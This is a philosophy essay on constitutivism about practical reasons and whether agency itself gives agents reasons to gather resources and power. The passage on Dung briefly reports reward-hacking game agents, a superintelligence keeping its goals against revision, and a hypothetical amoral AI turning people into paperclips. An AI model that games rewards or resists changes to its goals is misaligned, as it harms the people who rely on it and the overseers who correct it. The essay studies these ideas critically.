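Constitutivists often illustrate their view with chess. If Tomasz slides his bishop straight up the board, he hasn't made a chess move at all. If he moves it legally but leaves his queen undefended for no benefit, he has made a move, but a bad one, because it takes him further from checkmate. The rules and aim of chess make this criticism fair, even if he doesn't care about his queen.

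A standard for action has to allow for actions that fall short of it. If falling short always meant that one hadn't acted, nobody could act badly, and there would be no point in telling anyone to do better. Constitutivists therefore usually say that an agent must have the aim, or be disposed to follow the standard, but can still fall short of it.

The comparison fails at the fourth step. Tomasz can decline to play chess, and if he would rather burn the pieces to keep warm, the rules give him no reason not to. Even during a game, he may have a reason to play badly, for example if winning would lose him his house in a bet. Similarly, if a violent guest is coming to dinner, one ought to get rid of even an excellent knife. A constitutivist has to show that the standard of action gives people reasons even though the standards of chess and knives don't.

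### Korsgaard on willing an end

Most philosophers accept that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008, first published 1997) complains that they have said little about why. Her answer develops Immanuel Kant's remark that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as reason governs their actions.

Willing an end is more than wanting it. Ruth could spend years wanting the organ to play and do nothing about it. To will it, she has to resolve to bring it about. She can only do that through some means, so willing the end already commits her to the means.

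Suppose she can't mend the bellows without crawling through a loft full of spiders, which she dreads. She could decide that the organ isn't worth it. But if she claims to be set on repairing it, yet gives up whenever something frightens or distracts her, it is hard to see in what sense she wills the repair, since her fears and whims would determine what happened. A single lapse is different, because she then fails to meet a standard she has adopted.

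This would explain what is wrong with an agent who intends an end and refuses the necessary means, but it doesn't favour any particular end. The arsonist who wills the burning of Ruth's church commits himself to buying petrol in the same way. Because Korsgaard also thinks any reason for a means comes from a reason for the end, she concludes that the means-end principle can't be the only principle of practical reason.

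In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard tries to derive morality from agency as well. Other animals act on instinct, but people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. A person needs a principle to answer that question, and by acting on one she makes herself a single agent rather than a collection of competing impulses. Korsgaard calls this self-constitution and takes it to be the function of action. She argues that the person must be able to will the principle as a law for everyone, because genuine reasons must be acceptable to all rational agents. This is a version of Kant's categorical imperative, from which she derives moral requirements. In more recent work, she argues that Kant misunderstood how such principles, particularly the means-end principle, bind us.

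The step from having a principle to having one that everybody could accept seems the weakest. The arsonist might live by the principle of avenging every insult and stick to it for decades, even when tempted to forgive. Other people couldn't accept his principle, but he doesn't seem to lack unity. Korsgaard would reply that a consideration that counts only for him isn't really a reason. That may be true, but it is a claim about reasons, and the fact that agents have to hold themselves together isn't enough to support it.

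### Velleman on self-understanding

David Velleman thinks that action aims at self-understanding. Suppose Ruth is halfway up the hill to the church when she realises she has no idea why she is going there. She will probably stop until she remembers. On Velleman's view, a desire to understand what she is doing has influenced her all along, though she notices it only when something goes wrong.

This desire influences which of her other desires she acts on and how she fits them together. Say she is furious with the vicar but also wants his support for the grant. She could storm out of the meeting or stay and argue. She will tend towards whichever makes more sense to her, given what she knows about herself. Her reasons for doing something are the considerations that would make it intelligible to her. The better she would understand herself in doing something, the better it is as an action.

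In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman claims only that this aim encourages people to develop a moral way of life, not that morality follows from it. The encouragement may be weak in some cases. If the arsonist has held a grudge against the church for 20 years, setting fire to it might make perfect sense to him, and sparing it might baffle him.

### How much can agency supply?

Modest versions of constitutivism derive only norms of coherence or of taking means to ends. James Dreier, for instance, holds that being an agent involves a disposition to follow the rule of taking the acknowledged means to what one desires. Ambitious versions, such as those of Korsgaard, Alan Gewirth and Michael Smith, derive moral requirements. Velleman and Paul Katsafanas fall in between.

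Ambitious versions of the argument need a richer account of agency, so it is easier to fall outside that account and escape their norms. Almost anything that plans would be an agent in Dreier's sense, since even a machine that counts sand takes means to an end. But his rule gives the machine no reason to pursue any other end. Korsgaard's argument would give it such reasons, but only if it is an agent in her sense, able to step back from its impulses and choose a principle. Some constitutivists settle for norms that bind only agents like us, whose biology, psychology or culture leaves them no other way of acting. Those norms might be inescapable for Ruth without applying to the machine.

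### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) objects to the whole strategy. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever aim is supposedly constitutive of agency. It might buy leather and mend bellows just as Ruth does, without aiming to constitute itself. If Korsgaard told it that it wasn't really acting, it could reply that it was happy to perform "shmactions" and ask why it should care about being an agent.

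The shmagent is asking why it should care about the standards of agency, so those standards can't supply the answer. If the answer comes from somewhere else, at least one reason has a source outside agency. Constitutivism would then fail as an account of where reasons ultimately come from, even if everyone had an excellent reason to be an agent.

*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen, 2018) uses an example to explain Enoch's worry. Suppose someone invents a game of stealing food from children, with rules and a way to win, and then finds that he can't stop playing. Some thefts would be good moves in the game, but that gives him no reason to commit them. He would need a prior reason to follow the rules, and Enoch thinks the same is true of the standards of agency.

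### Is there anywhere else to stand?

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Its scope is wider, because anyone who plays chess, keeps bees or changes from one to the other is exercising agency. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can think about whether to go on playing without making a move in the game, but anyone who thinks about whether to go on being an agent is already exercising agency, because only agents weigh reasons for and against something they might do.

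Ruth can still stop being an agent by taking a sleeping pill or killing herself, but either would be an action, and she would follow the standards of agency in deciding whether to do it. Likewise, a shmagent that argues with Korsgaard is asking for reasons, so Ferrero counts it as an agent already. A being that was indifferent to reasons might make the same sounds, but they wouldn't be an objection to constitutivism.

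Enoch suggested that someone who can't stop being an agent might still act half-heartedly or under protest. Ferrero compares this to someone forced at gunpoint to play chess. She makes legal moves but doesn't care about winning, and she would cheat if it helped her. She is only pretending to play. But pretending is something people do on purpose, so nobody could pretend to be an agent without being one.

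In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch answers that it doesn't matter who could raise the question. He imagines a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing philosophy papers corrupts the intellect. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, everyone else who writes papers still has a problem. Enoch also calls himself a reluctant patriot. He thinks patriotism is unjustified but can't help caring how his country's tennis players do in the Davis Cup, and the fact that he can't help it doesn't show that he should care.

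The patriot isn't a perfect parallel, since he can think about his patriotism without relying on it, whereas Ruth can't think about what to do without relying on her agency. But Enoch seems right that a standard doesn't gain authority just because someone can't avoid it. Ferrero accepts that his argument disarms the shmagent without refuting it. His argument also allows that an agent could discover, by its own standards, that its commitments conflict, though he thinks it is up to the critics to find such a conflict. This is a reasonable defence against one version of the objection, but it doesn't explain why the standards of agency give anyone a reason.

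### Doing without a reason to be an agent

Paakkunainen thinks both sides have been arguing about the wrong question. She accepts that a being could think without ever acting, follow Enoch's argument, and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. But she argues that constitutivists don't need agents to have such a reason.

If there were a reason to be an agent that didn't come from the nature of agency, it would be no use to constitutivists, who try to trace all reasons to agency. If it did come from the nature of agency, they would still have to explain how, as they must for every other reason. She argues that the lack of such a reason therefore needn't undermine constitutivism, since having one wouldn't support it.

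She compares this with explaining why a hundred objects are red. One can explain this by how their surfaces reflect light, and perhaps by how people see, without appealing to another red thing that makes them red. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why Ruth has a reason to mend the bellows, even if she has no prior reason to be an agent.

This shows that Enoch can't simply assume that a reason must rest on another reason. But his comparison with games still has some force, because the standards of a game don't seem to give anyone a reason unless there is already a reason to play. Constitutivists have to explain why agency is an exception. Paakkunainen agrees, though she points out that they owed this explanation before Enoch invented the shmagent. She says Enoch has in effect conceded that he has no positive argument that agency must be like games. He has since connected his objection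 with G. E. Moore's open question argument, according to which we can always sensibly ask whether something with certain natural properties is good. If that is the real worry, it applies to any attempt to explain norms by natural facts, so constitutivism has no special problem.

Paakkunainen also sketches how the missing explanation might go. People who deliberate well take their reasons into account. If deliberating well were the same as deliberating well as an agent, one could define reasons as the considerations an agent takes into account when it deliberates in that way. But it is hard to show that the two are the same. Deliberating well as a jewel thief, for example, is clearly different from deliberating well, since a good jewel thief gives weight to the wrong things.

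She suggests testing an account of agency by whether the considerations it counts, and the weight it gives them, match our firmest judgements about reasons. A close match would be good evidence if nobody had adjusted the account to produce it. But a match could also occur if reasons existed independently and agents were built to respond to them. Paakkunainen answers that constitutivists must describe agency without mentioning reasons, and that a match would then favour their explanation. It is hard to find a description that is independent of our views about reasons and still rich enough to yield reasons. On a description as thin as Dreier's, the arsonist wouldn't have to give the congregation any weight.

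Leffler (2019) thinks the shmagency objection still has no adequate answer. He accepts that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but says this doesn't address existing shmagents who are considering whether to become agents. He also considers the reply that we ought to be agents because agency is valuable. Michael Bratman makes a related point about planning, which he thinks is inseparable from governing our own lives and acting with other people. Someone who rejected the norms of planning would have to give up both.

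Few people would want to, but this makes the authority of the norms depend on how much the whole package matters. Leffler objects that it is unclear how much we ought to care about the value of agency, so the norms that depend on it are unclear too. In his 2024 paper, he pressed the shmagency objection against constitutivist accounts of coherence, so even the modest versions face it. The constitutivists' best replies show that the objection doesn't refute their view, but not yet how a standard of agency becomes a reason or how weighty that reason would be.

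### Reasons that an agent ignores

Even if some ambitious version of constitutivism is true, it doesn't tell us what agents will do. Being an agent might give the arsonist a reason to spare the church, but he could still burn it down. Constitutivists need this to be possible because a standard has to be one that agents can fail to meet, just as chess has to allow bad moves.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes a similar point about a different view, moral internalism. Strong internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. Olle Häggström has argued that if internalism is true and there are objective moral truths that we can know, then a superintelligent machine would have to be moral, because it would know those truths and be motivated to act on them. These assumptions are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey,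 about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what such judgements will cause. A strong internalist can accept that a professor of ethics might write brilliantly about duty and feel no inclination to do hers. He will say that she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to act, or that she doesn't fully grasp what "ought" means. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist will conclude only that it never really judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung says, isn't comforting.

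He doesn't discuss constitutivism, but much the same reply works against the argument that a superintelligence must be moral because it is an agent. If agents can fall short of the standards of agency, a superintelligence can be an agent and still behave terribly. If behaving that badly means it isn't an agent, it is just as dangerous.

Constitutivism may support some weaker predictions. If Velleman is right, the desire for self-understanding influences everything an agent does. But to use this in a forecast, we would have to know that a system was an agent in his sense and how strong the desire was compared with its other motives. Calling the system an agent because it plans well wouldn't establish either.

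Dung also considers the argument that if a superintelligence can out-think us about everything, it should be better at moral reasoning and at questioning its own goals. He accepts that it might be, but replies that it would also need a motive to change its goals. Like Bostrom, he expects it usually to have a motive to keep them. He admits that people do revise their goals, though perhaps not the most basic ones, such as getting food and air.

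Peter Railton's version is harder to dismiss. He suggests that a system might learn to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation as part of learning to respond to evidence, so that it would be hard to remove the first ability without damaging the second. Dung treats this as another argument about ability, but if responding to those features includes caring about them, Railton's claim is also about motives. It could then be true of the systems people build even if an amoral superintelligence is possible.

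Dung's evidence on the other side comes from reinforcement learning, in which engineers can train a system to earn almost any reward they specify very well. Some systems trained on video games have learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of playing as the designers intended. He leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks under such varied rewards. If it couldn't, the need for broad skills would limit which goals a very capable system could have. To find out, we would have to study how systems acquire their skills, because the answer doesn't follow from a definition of agency.

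## Would those reasons favour gathering resources and power?

If constitutivists are right that being an agent gives everyone some reasons, those reasons might still have nothing to do with money or power. Velleman's agents aim to understand themselves, and a sudden fortune could easily leave Ruth understanding herself less. But other philosophers start from things closer to Bostrom's list, such as what agents need to act at all, the abilities they use when they act, or power itself. If one of them is right, convergent pressure could be a reason that every agent has. It would then matter how much gathering that reason supports, and whether an agent may gather at other people's expense.

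### Gewirth on what every agent needs

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts must grant everyone certain rights or else contradict herself. He doesn't begin by assuming that anyone has rights. He begins with what an agent has to accept from her own point of view. For Ruth, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. She is trying to get the organ to play, so she regards this as good, or at least as worth acting for.
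2. She can't pursue this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so she must regard them as things she has to have.
3. She must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
4. Her ground for claiming this right is just that she is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so she must grant them the same right.

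Gewirth uses "freedom" to mean controlling what one does by one's own unforced choice, knowing the relevant circumstances. He divides well-being into three levels. The most basic is life, health and enough peace of mind to act. The second is keeping what one already has, which theft and lies threaten. The third is having the means to achieve more, such as education and income.

The second step closely resembles instrumental convergence, but Gewirth asks what an agent can't do without, while Bostrom asks what would improve its chances. Suppose Ruth needs £900 a month for food, heating and medicine, and on any less she would be too ill to pursue a project. Another £100 would be useful, but she can act without it. Her need for necessary means therefore gives her a reason to have £900 a month, but no more. The convergence argument favours more money as long as it would help.

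But the amount that counts as enough can rise. If food prices might double next winter, Ruth will need savings to be sure she can still act next year. If someone might steal the savings, she will need a way to protect them, and the same reasoning can lead someone, like Hobbes's king, to seek more power to secure what he already has. Gewirth's last level of well-being also favours having more, since nearly everyone could achieve more with a higher income. But he holds that when people's rights conflict, priority goes to whatever is more necessary for acting, so Ruth couldn't justify taking Tomasz's food money by pointing to what she would achieve with it.

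### From "I need this" to "you mustn't take it"

That protection for Tomasz depends on the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. Gewirth defends the step by arguing that Ruth would contradict herself if she denied that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone. She would be accepting that they may take these things, and so that she may end up without them, when she has already said that she must have them.

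It isn't clear that she contradicts herself, because "I must have it" is about what her purposes require, while "they may take it" is about what other people are allowed to do. Two shipwrecked sailors might swim towards a plank that can hold only one of them. Each needs it to survive and do anything else, and will fight for it, but can still think the other does nothing wrong by fighting too. Bernard Williams made an objection of this kind in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent can want others not to interfere, and resist them if they do, without thinking that she is setting rules for them.

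Gewirth said that the right is only prudential at this stage, meaning that Ruth claims it on the basis of her own interests and not yet on moral grounds. This makes it more plausible that she would claim the right, but harder to see why her claim should matter to Tomasz or why consistency would require her to respect his. She does have to admit that he needs his freedom as much as she needs hers and has the same reason to protect it, but Hobbes's farmers could both admit that and still fight over the field.

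If Gewirth's step works, an agent with a reason to secure what it needs also has a duty not to take it from others. If the step fails, a strong agent's needs give it a reason to take from anyone weaker, though only until it has enough.

Korsgaard faces a similar problem. In *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden (2018) grants that agency is a source of binding norms and asks how those norms could come to protect other people. On his reading, Korsgaard argues that people who act together must treat each other's reasons as their own, and that everyone has to act together with at least her own later self. Nobody can decide in advance to respect only herself, because who she is depends on what she goes on to do, so Korsgaard concludes that she must respect everyone.

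Walden replies with the example of settlers on a prairie without property lines. A settler whose house is half built may not know where it will end, but he can still refuse to build a joint one with his neighbour. Similarly, the arsonist may not know who he will become, but he can be sure that he isn't the vicar. The duty to respect one's partners also leaves him free to end a partnership as soon as cheating would benefit him. Walden traces the problem to Korsgaard's starting point, an agent who could apparently succeed alone. He suggests that nobody can be an agent unless other people can interpret her, which would give them some authority from the start. Gewirth's starting point has the same weakness, since Ruth's need for food involves Tomasz only if he happens to have the food.

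### What would an ideal agent want?

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) brings other people into the argument by asking what an excellent agent would be like. He says that we can rank agents, like parasites, by how good they are at being what they are. A good parasite lives well off its host, and we can call it good without approving of it. A good agent finds out what the world is like and realises its desires in it. An ideal agent has both abilities fully and robustly, meaning that it would still use them well in different circumstances.

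The two abilities can conflict. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, illustrates this with an agent that wants to hold a particular belief. Suppose Ruth wants to believe that the organ's wooden frame is sound. If she were perfectly good at getting what she wants, she would believe it even when the evidence pointed to rot, which would make her worse at knowing the world. Smith removes the conflict by giving the ideal agent a stronger desire not to interfere with its own ability to form beliefs. This desire must also cover the agent's future, or the agent might arrange today to deceive itself next year. The agent also depends on other people, and Smith thinks it would be arbitrary for the agent to care about its own abilities but not theirs.

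So an ideal agent wants everyone to have these abilities, which Smith calls wanting to help, and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He also thinks people's reasons for action depend on what ideal versions of them would want them to do. If he is right, Ruth has reason to help and not to interfere, even if she cares only about the organ.

Smith treats power as an alternative way of keeping one's agency secure. An agent without these desires could still avoid interference if other people's wishes happened to fit its own, if it lived beyond their reach, or if it was strong enough to dominate them. He objects that all three are fragile. The strong agent might have been weaker, and then others would have interfered with it. If others recognise a reason not to interfere, and have enough self-control to act on it when they don't feel like it, the agent no longer depends on being stronger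 than they are.

This gives most agents a good reason to prefer mutual restraint, but the reason weakens as domination becomes more secure. If a warlord would have kept control in 60 of 100 slightly different versions of events, and mutual restraint would have protected him in 90, restraint is more robust. But a ruler who would have kept control in 99 is safer dominating, and Tarsney thought convergence predicts most in cases of near-absolute power. Smith could reply that he is comparing ideas of an ideal agent, not advising a ruler, and that he imagines ideal agents living together, who can't all dominate one another. That is fair, but his argument then starts from a world in which everybody's agency has to be secure at once.

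### Missiles, peaches and beetles

*Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, by Lindeman, offers a partial defence against three objections from Bukoski's *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016). In the objection about authority, Bukoski thinks that "ideal" changes its meaning halfway through Smith's argument, from being excellent as an agent to having desires that survive rational criticism, and that only the latter bears on anyone's reasons. Lindeman replies that an agent without the desires to help and not interfere would be liable to damage her own judgement. She could then judge correctly what was desirable only by luck, and a fully rational agent doesn't rely on luck.

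Bukoski also asks why a good agent should have to keep itself going, when a good missile destroys itself. Lindeman answers that even a missile's guidance system must last until the missile reaches its target, and that an agent's abilities never reach such an endpoint. Spending time with friends is never complete in the way that telling a joke is complete after the punchline. An agent's deepest desires, such as to look after her family or stay healthy, can go on being realised indefinitely, whereas her desire for a peach ends once she has eaten it.

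Lindeman writes about which desires an ideal agent must have, but her reasoning seems to apply to money too. On her reading, an ideal agent has, as far as it can control this, whatever it might need to remain ideal, however unlikely the need. If Ruth might one day need £1,000 for medicine, she might also need £1 million for a treatment that nobody has invented yet, and no sum covers every possibility. So robustness appears to support gathering as much as possible, whereas Gewirth's argument supported gathering enough. The case is weaker for an agent whose desires can all be completed. Lindeman's examples are people, and Bostrom's machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips seems more like the missile than like them.

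The remaining objection is that Smith treats an agent's relation to other people like her relation to her own future self. Lindeman thinks it is enough that agents depend on one another. Suppose Ruth gets Tomasz thrown out of the grant competition by lying about him, and he gives up studying beetles in disgust. Ten years later, nobody in the valley recognises the deathwatch beetle in the church roof. Ruth has damaged her own prospects by damaging his. Since she can't know whom she will need, the ideal version of her would want not to hinder anyone.

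But other people can be threats too. Lindeman notes that an agent who helps someone may unintentionally help him to obstruct her later, and that Smith has to explain why the agent isn't then undermining herself. If even the remotest chance that Ruth will need Tomasz gives her a reason to leave him alone, the remotest chance that he will attack her seems to give her a reason to disarm him. Hobbes drew the second conclusion from much the same uncertainty. This looks like the weakest point in the argument, and Lindeman herself isn't convinced that the project succeeds.

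### Competing and helping

If Smith's argument succeeds, it is unclear whether Ruth may compete with Tomasz for the £10,000, because winning would interfere with his plans. On Smith's account, the desire not to interfere covers other people's desires only if they can be realised without interfering with someone else's. Tomasz would interfere with Ruth's plans if he won, so this condition seems to release them both, and the account doesn't settle who should have the money. Smith accepts that his reasons are vague in content and weight. He thinks philosophers might make them somewhat more precise, but that people will still need to agree on social rules. These would presumably include rules about property and grants.

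The reason to help can also favour gathering resources. Hospitals and schools, which keep people able to think and act, cost money. An agent with the desires Smith describes might therefore want far more resources than it could use for itself.

Davis argues that when helping conflicts with not interfering, we should presume in favour of not interfering. On a stronger version of his claim, not interfering is always required and helping only sometimes. In one of his examples, learning econometrics would improve his own ability to know the world, but he very much wants not to spend his summers on it, so anyone who made him would be interfering. He adds that these requirements concern what each agent does, not total interference. So Ruth may not rob Tomasz to pay for a hospital, or even to prevent two other robberies.

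Smith thinks people have reason to help others and not interfere with them, and otherwise to do whatever they want. Resources help people do what they want, so within those limits the convergent pressure toward resources still counts as an ordinary reason based on desire. An agent that wanted very little would have little reason to gather anything for itself.

### Power as overcoming resistance

So far, power has meant the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas (2013) draws on Friedrich Nietzsche to argue that all action aims at power in a different sense, that of seeking and overcoming resistance to one's ends. A climber who picks a route because it is hard pursues this kind of power, although she gains no control over anyone. Tarsney's agent with absolute power could bring about anything with certainty, so it might find very little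 to overcome.

The obvious objection to the claim that every action aims at power is that people watch bad sitcoms. According to Silk's (2013) review, Katsafanas answers that even a viewer has to pay attention, support herself on the couch and resist wanting to do other things. But Silk imagines a viewer who is lying down facing the screen and doesn't mind if her eyes close. Even if she meets some resistance, it seems odd to say that she is aiming at it. Katsafanas can also say that a small action has the aim if it belongs to a larger one that does, as moving a pen can be part of writing a difficult paper. Silk points out that this would make it far too easy to show that every action aims at power, since every action is part of living a life and it is plausible that everyone seeks some challenges in life.

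Katsafanas goes further, and argues that agents commit themselves to as much power as possible. Silk reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Anyone who acts aims to approve of her action, given full knowledge of what brought it about.
2. The will to power is among the causes of every action.
3. So anyone who acts commits herself to approving of the will to power.
4. Nobody can justifiably approve of an aim and decline to fulfil it as far as possible.
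5. So anyone who acts commits herself to as much power as possible.

Silk doubts that approving of an action means approving of everything that caused it. Ruth may be glad that she took on the organ without approving of the envy of the next village that got her started. Someone can also aim to approve of something and fail. Against the fourth step, Silk says that someone could reasonably approve of making money without approving of making as much as possible.

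Katsafanas wants a maximal aim because, he objects, Korsgaard and Velleman show at most that agents aim at some degree of unity or self-understanding. An act that produces a little self-understanding would then meet the aim, and nothing would explain why there is more reason to do an act that produces a lot. Silk replies that an aim can come in degrees without being an aim at the highest degree. The makers of a horror film want it to be scary, and the scarier the better, but they needn't be trying to make it as scary as possible.

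This leaves room for a position between "enough" and "as much as possible", which is that more is better. Suppose Ruth earns the £900 a month she needs in order to act, and could earn £1,300 by working on Saturdays. If her only reason is to have enough, the extra £400 adds nothing. If more is better, she has a reason to work on Saturdays, though choir practice might outweigh it. If she has to aim at the maximum, even £1,300 falls short, because she could work on Sundays too. Bostrom's argument, read as an argument about reasons, needs only the claim that more is better, which leaves open how much better.

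### Power and other values

If seeking resistance were all that mattered, people would have strong reason to hold their hands in a fire, since doing so means overcoming a great deal. Katsafanas therefore allows reasons from other values, such as self-preservation, to outweigh reasons from power. As Silk points out, this undercuts another of Katsafanas's arguments for maximising power, that anyone who regularly neglects it is ignoring reasons. Someone who does what she has most reason to do hasn't ignored the opposing reasons.

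But Katsafanas also gives power a privileged status, under which other values provide reasons only if they don't conflict with it. Silk finds a contradiction here. On the book's definition, a value conflicts with power if it gives a reason to do something that power gives a reason not to do. Self-preservation gives a reason to keep one's hand out of the fire, and power gives a reason not to, so the two conflict. Self-preservation then provides no reason and can't outweigh anything. To repair this, Silk suggests counting a value as conflicting with power only if the two clash in a wide enough range of circumstances.

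Even with the repair, it is hard to see what protects other people. Silk brings up the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, who wholeheartedly shares the sadistic values of his father, a dictator. Oppressing people can be difficult, and JoJo's values seem compatible with seeking difficulty. Katsafanas says that power isn't brute domination, and that most people value human life. But JoJo doesn't value human life, and Silk asks whether he would then have most reason to overcome his victims' resistance.

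### An offer to make everything easy

Suppose someone offers Ruth an enormous fund and a brilliant staff. As soon as she takes anything on, the staff will step in and finish it without any effort from her. Nobody else loses anything by the arrangement.

The convergence argument favours accepting the fund, because it makes Ruth more likely to get whatever result she wants. On Gewirth's argument, she has no right to demand the fund, because she can already act without it. But she may accept it, since it would let her achieve more and deprives nobody. She would have to refuse if her benefactor had raised the money by emptying a town's food stores.

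Smith's account also seems to favour accepting, since Ruth could realise more of her desires and help other people. But if she stops learning how anything works, she will be helpless when the staff leave, and her agency will be less robust. Forcing them to stay would interfere with them. So she has a reason to accept and another to keep up her own skills.

On Katsafanas's account, Ruth has a reason to refuse. As a rough picture, we can rate how much difficulty she would overcome in repairing the organ, from 0 to 10, and multiply that by her chance of success. The difficulty ratings below are invented.

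| How Ruth repairs the organ | Chance it plays | Difficulty | Chance × difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| with her own savings | 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| with the £10,000 grant | 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| with the fund and the staff | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The 0.1 is for paying attention while the staff work, which should count if the sitcom viewer's attention does. The grant is better than her savings both for getting the organ to play and for overcoming resistance. The fund is the best of the three for getting the organ to play but by far the worst for overcoming resistance. So an agent that seeks power in Katsafanas's sense has a reason to want resources that make a hard task achievable, as boots do for a climber, and a reason to avoid resources that remove the difficulty, as a helicopter to the summit would.

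Ruth's concern for the organ could outweigh her reason to refuse, and that reason would mostly disappear if she could take the money and send the staff away whenever she liked. But on the terms offered, accepting removes an option she had before. If she only wants the organ to play, she loses nothing. If she also wants to have repaired it against the odds, no amount of money can get the staff to do that for her. Tarsney's interiority then fails, as it did when the dialect speakers distrusted anyone rich. And if Katsafanas is right about what action is, every agent wants something of this kind.

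## Can other considerations outweigh the pressure if nothing explains their weight?

Ruth has promised Tomasz that she will spend Saturday on the hill helping him set beetle traps. On Friday a donor offers her extra money for the organ, but only if she meets him in town on Saturday. As before, the money would improve the organ's chances by an amount worth 10. Most people would say her promise outweighs this gain, but they would probably find it harder to say how much the promise weighs, and why.

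That hardly matters for one Saturday. But people say the same thing about convergent pressure in general, namely that other considerations outweigh an agent's reason to gather whatever it can. A critic could challenge them like this:

1. Every agent has some reason to gain resources.
2. Only something that has weight itself can defeat that reason.
3. All reasons get their authority from the nature of agency.
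4. So whatever defeats the reason to gain resources must get its weight from the nature of agency too, or from a source that the theory has not supplied.
5. Until someone identifies the source and shows that it supplies enough weight, "something outweighs it" is not yet an answer.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, and no philosopher seems to have published it in this form. It starts by recasting Bostrom's claim about usefulness as a claim about reasons, much as Schroeder did for reasons that nearly any desire would support. The claim that all reasons come from agency is the most ambitious form of constitutivism.

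In a related objection, Katsafanas (2018) argues in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* that an agent could aim at self-understanding and be satisfied with "the merest scrap" of it. He calls this a severe problem for constitutivists. He asks why one reason that comes from agency is stronger than another, but doesn't ask what could defeat a reason to gain resources.

### Choosing a number

Decision theory can settle what Ruth does without answering the challenge. If her utility function puts 5 on keeping the promise, she meets the donor, because 10 is more than 5. If it puts 20 on the promise, she goes up the hill. Both functions are coherent, and nothing in the theory favours one over the other.

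She could try to work out the number from her past behaviour. Suppose she gave up a gain of 15 last spring to keep a similar promise, and broke another in the summer for a gain of 30. A utility function that fits both choices values keeping the promise at between 15 and 30, so we can predict that she will keep it on Saturday. But the arsonist may have been just as consistent about avenging insults. If the number only summarises someone's choices, it can't justify them. Similarly, an engineer who writes 20 into a machine decides how it will treat promises, but doesn't show that they deserve that weight.

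### Opposing weight from agency itself

A constitutivist could say that the promise and the money get their weight from the same source. This is fairly easy on Katsafanas's account, which relies on the principle that anyone who aims at something has some reason to do what would achieve it. An alcoholic who aims to have another drink has a reason to have one, though his other aims may outweigh it. Constitutive aims differ from other aims only in that nobody can get rid of them, so the reasons they give apply to everyone. Ruth's aim of being a good friend can therefore give her a reason to help Tomasz, and that reason can compete with her reason to get the money.

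But this works only for agents who happen to have the opposing aim. An agent that cares only about its organ has no friendship to weigh against the pressure. A constitutivist who wants a counterweight that binds every agent has to derive it from a constitutive aim.

Velleman's account suggests how the promise might outweigh the money. Ruth thinks of herself as someone who keeps her word, so leaving Tomasz alone on the hill would make less sense to her than disappointing the donor. Velleman says roughly that the better reason is the one that provides the better rationale, so she has more reason to keep her promise. This would answer the question, because it judges both options by one standard. But it gives the wrong result for someone who thinks of himself as ruthless. It also changes what the money is worth, since the figure of 10 measured how much the money would help the organ, not how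 well Ruth would understand herself in going after it.

The challenge could be even harder to answer if gaining resources were itself a constitutive aim, one that an agent needs in order to be an agent. When two aims conflict, it seems that a rational agent has to give one of them up. Since it can't give up a constitutive aim, it seems that it must always break the promise.

That doesn't follow, because an agent can keep an aim without always putting it first. Katsafanas describes a chess player who sees a checkmate in two moves but declines it to prolong the game and try out a new strategy. He still aims at checkmate, though he would no longer be playing chess if he made no effort to achieve it. An agent with a constitutive aim of gaining resources could turn down the donor's money on Saturday and remain an agent. The chess example doesn't show how often it should do so, or for what other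 ends.

### Values that don't depend on agency

Perhaps Ruth should keep her promise because Tomasz is relying on her, and his reliance would matter whatever agents were like. If so, the claim that all reasons come from agency is false, and the challenge fails at that point. Someone who never accepted the claim can say this without giving anything up.

A constitutivist who relies on independent values to explain promises gives up much of constitutivism's appeal, which was that it seemed to avoid two old problems for reasons that don't depend on anyone's aims. Katsafanas describes both problems. Bernard Williams asked how such a reason could move a person whose motives have nothing to do with it, and J. L. Mackie complained that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe.

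She could retreat to the claim that agency is one source of reasons among several. Silk discusses an example that suggests how the sources might combine. An actor improvises the part of a mobster who wants to avenge his lover but also to avoid a fight that would hurt his business. Katsafanas says the actor needn't have failed if his character forgoes revenge, even if revenge would make more sense for the character, because the actor may also want to surprise the audience. Silk replies that a real mobster's case is different. If he has a violent temper and forgoes revenge knowing that this makes less sense for him, his action is deficient by Velleman's standard, though it may still be what he ought to do.

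Silk seems right about this. But then the "ought" comes from a source other than self-understanding, and that source has to count for more than self-understanding does. So a constitutivist who accepts several sources of reasons still has to explain how reasons from different sources compare.

Silk also points out that being an agent might commit us to valuing something even if our agency isn't what makes it valuable. A constitutivist could therefore say that reasons get their weight from independent values, and use the nature of agency only to show that nobody can consistently ignore those values. This view is coherent, but much less ambitious than explaining all reasons by agency.

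Independent values can also take weight away from the other side, as they did with the arsonist's petrol.

### Reasons that lose without being lighter

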